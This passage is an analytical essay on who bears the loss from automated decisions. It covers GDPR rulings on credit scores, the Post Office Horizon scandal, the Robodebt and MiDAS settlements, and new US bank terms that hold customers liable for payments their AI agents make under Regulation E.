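The GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits agency will usually rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, so what its claimants can demand depends heavily on the safeguards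 in that law.

European data protection authorities do not let an agency avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an officer click "approve" on every case. Their guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and found the company's human review little more than symbolic. An officer who approves a suspension after 18 seconds would probably not meet that standard either.

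The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that the right also applies to risk scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave only an outline and said the decision had been the bank's. The German court that referred the case observed that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

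The EU court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have had to answer the applicant, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank would not have known how the score worked. The ruling fits the earlier distinction between advice and control because it depends on the score's effect in practice. But the court did not define "strongly". If a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, a judge still has to find out whether staff examined those applications or just followed the scores.

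A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with explanations. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a long description of every step would be enough. Dun & Bradstreet could, for example, explain how different data would have changed the result. If it considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to give that information to the regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

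An explanation such as "You would have passed if your income had been €200 higher" is useful to someone whose recorded income is €200 too low. It is less useful to someone whose data is correct but whose score is wrong, because she also needs evidence that such scores are often wrong for people like her, which she is unlikely to have.

### When courts presume the computer is right

The British Post Office scandal involved ordinary accounting software, not AI. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Bugs in Horizon could make a branch appear short of money. The Post Office held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, responsible for these shortfalls, and many paid from their savings. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases connected with Horizon,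 most of them brought by the Post Office itself.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed instructions from the helpline. The helpline often told subpostmasters that nobody else had the problem. Each complaint therefore looked like one person's mistake or dishonesty, although the complaints together were evidence of a fault.

The law of evidence made the accusations harder to answer. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs, and a subpostmaster who didn't know a log existed was unlikely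 to ask for it.

The presumption also has a statistical flaw, because a low error rate per transaction doesn't make the software an unlikely cause of a given shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches each record 2,000 transactions a week, or about a billion a year, and the software gets one in a million wrong, which makes about 1,000 errors. If half of them leave a branch short and 100 subpostmasters a year steal, the software causes 500 of the 600 shortfalls, leaving aside honest human mistakes. The software would be right 99.9999% of the time, but any given shortfall would still be more likely to come from a software error than from theft.

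In December 2019, after 555 subpostmasters sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Appeals against convictions then went so slowly that in May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed its own law. By late 2025 the government had paid more than £1.2 billion in redress to over 9,000 people. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal.

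The presumption that computers work correctly remained in force after the convictions were quashed. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing it, but it still applied at the end of that year. Under the old rule, prosecutors would have to prove that every breath-testing device and speed camera worked, even when nobody had a reason to doubt it. In 2021, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer specialists made a better proposal, that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known faults, audits and changes. The Post Office could easily have disclosed this information, though doing so would have been very embarrassing for it.

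Benefit agencies can create a similar presumption without any rule of evidence, as Centrelink did with Robodebt's averaged figures.

### Ten years for Robodebt, nine for Michigan

Refunds return only the money the state took. Victims in both countries had to sue to be compensated for other harm, such as a lost home, a ruined credit record or years of worry.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| First faulty decisions | July 2015 | October 2013 |
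| Class action begins | November 2019 | September 2015 |
| Compensation agreed | A$112 million in November 2020, and A$475 million in September 2025 | US$20 million in October 2022 |
| Time from first faulty decisions to latest settlement | 10 years | 9 years |

The first Robodebt settlement, which came on top of the refunds and included legal costs, would have given each person A$280 if divided equally among 400,000 people. That is little more than interest on the money. The lawyers reopened the case after the royal commission uncovered evidence that officials had known of the legal problems. The second settlement comes to nearly A$1,190 each on the same basis, not counting separate sums for legal and administrative costs. Actual shares depend on what happened to each person. The inquiry had a large practical effect because a recipient disputing a A$4,950 debt could never have obtained that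 evidence alone.

Michigan's agency had refunded about US$21 million by 2017, but the state fought the claim for further damages. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 because it was filed too late. The state's Supreme Court revived it in 2019, and ruled four to three in July 2022 that people could sue the state for money over such a breach of their constitutional rights. The parties settled within three months, and a judge gave final approval in early 2024. A person whose tax refund the state seized in 2014 could therefore wait a decade for compensation. The people who designed the system did not pay in either case, so the cost fell first on the victims and later on taxpayers.

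### Bank terms for customers' AI agents

American banks began to settle the question of loss in advance after they detected outside agents in customers' accounts. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, and The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) describe the main changes:

| Bank | Date of change | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 October 2026 | Third parties may not log in with a customer's details. A customer who lets an outside AI in anyway accepts all risks and losses, even from actions she did not intend. |
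| Citi | Week of 16 November | The bank treats an agent's transactions as approved by the customer. |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | An agent's instructions count as the customer's own, even if the agent exceeds its mandate. The customer must be able to prove that she revoked its access. |

Wells Fargo's terms have attracted the most attention. They treat an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). The bank does not monitor what agents do, and the customer bears the risk even if someone has manipulated the agent with malicious text. The terms define an agent so broadly that a simple scheduled bookkeeping script could count as one.

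To end an agent's authority, the customer must revoke it in time, keep evidence that she did so, and show it to the bank on request. She remains responsible until the bank has been notified. Suppose she tells the agent's developer on Monday to cut off access, the agent sends US$600 on Wednesday, and she tells the bank on Friday. Under these terms, she bears the loss even if she can prove that she contacted the developer on Monday. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer has done everything right and can prove it, but the agent keeps acting.

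The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorised, including ones they "did not want or intend", until the bank had been told and had a reasonable chance to act. But those people have their own usernames, and the bank offers tools to limit some of them to viewing the account. An outside agent that uses the customer's own password has no separate username and can't be restricted with those tools.

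### What Regulation E protects

Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan Chase's terms both apply only as far as the law allows. For consumers, the main law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which is implemented by a federal rule called Regulation E. The Act does not protect business accounts.

When a thief uses a stolen card or password, the customer loses at most US$50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and at most US$500 if she tells it later. But if she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can also lose everything taken between the end of those 60 days and when she tells the bank. The bank must normally investigate within ten business days, but in most cases it can take up to 45 days if it provisionally puts the money back, much as a benefits agency might keep paying during an appeal.

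These limits cover only "unauthorized" transfers, which the rule defines as those started by someone other than the customer, without actual authority and without benefit to her. The rule excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave her card or password, until she tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. According to the official commentary, she is fully liable if a relative or colleague exceeds the permission she gave. This is why revocation matters so much in Wells Fargo's terms.

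An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank can argue that the agent is a tool, so the customer made the payment herself. It can also argue that she gave her password to the company behind the agent, which should then be treated like the relative. The customer could answer that she never authorised anyone to make this particular payment. Colliander reports that no regulator or court has decided whether an agent counts as someone the customer gave access to.

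Her answer would often conflict with the requirement that she received no benefit, which Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, expects to be an issue in such disputes. Suppose an agent pays US$380 to her credit card when she had asked for the minimum of US$25. The extra US$355 reduces her debt, so she has benefited, even if her rent payment then fails. Lande notes that the rule also covers "incorrect" transfers, but this may not help her, because the bank sent exactly the amount the agent requested.

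Many disputes will concern conditions nobody stated. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within the traveller's stated limits, but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller could argue that enough time to change planes was an implied condition. Lawyers expect such questions to end up in court, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

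### The banks' case and the customers'

Wells Fargo demands proof because customers can grant and revoke an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot always see it. This concern is fair, and a bank that had to refund every payment a customer later called a mistake would also attract false claims and would probably block agents altogether. Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, wants AI developers to be responsible for accidents, since they build the software and real money is at stake.

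The terms go further than this reasoning supports. Under the 1978 act, the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Customers can notify the bank by telephone, and they cannot sign away their rights under the act. If the act covers an agent's payment, the bank may therefore be unable to refuse a refund just because the customer kept no evidence of revocation. Many customers will not know this and may give up when the bank points to the contract. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

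If the act does not cover such payments, the customer may be unable to recover her loss from anyone. An opinion article, American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, warns that banks may not be liable for an authorised agent's errors, which could leave consumers unprotected, although liability could shift to the company that provides the agent. The customer is the party least able to prevent these errors. She can choose a cautious agent and set a low limit, but she cannot test the agent on thousands of payments or correct its software. The developer can do both. The bank can offer the agent a connection with a spending cap and let the customer cancel that connection on the bank's website, so that the bank's records would show she had revoked access.

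Under British law, payment firms can bear losses even when the customer approved the payment. Since October 2024, they have had to refund up to £85,000 to most victims of scams that trick people into sending money, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. The rule does not cover an AI agent's mistake when no scam is involved, but it gives both firms a reason to stop suspicious transfers.

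A similar division could work for agents if the bank kept a record of each mandate, as Singapore's SAFR framework envisages. If the customer's recorded instruction is "pay my card" and the agent pays all US$380, she should bear the result, because the instruction allowed it. If the instruction is "minimum payment only" and the agent still pays the full amount, the developer should cover the failed rent payment and the bank charges that follow. The bank should pay if it let the transfer through after she had cancelled the agent's access.
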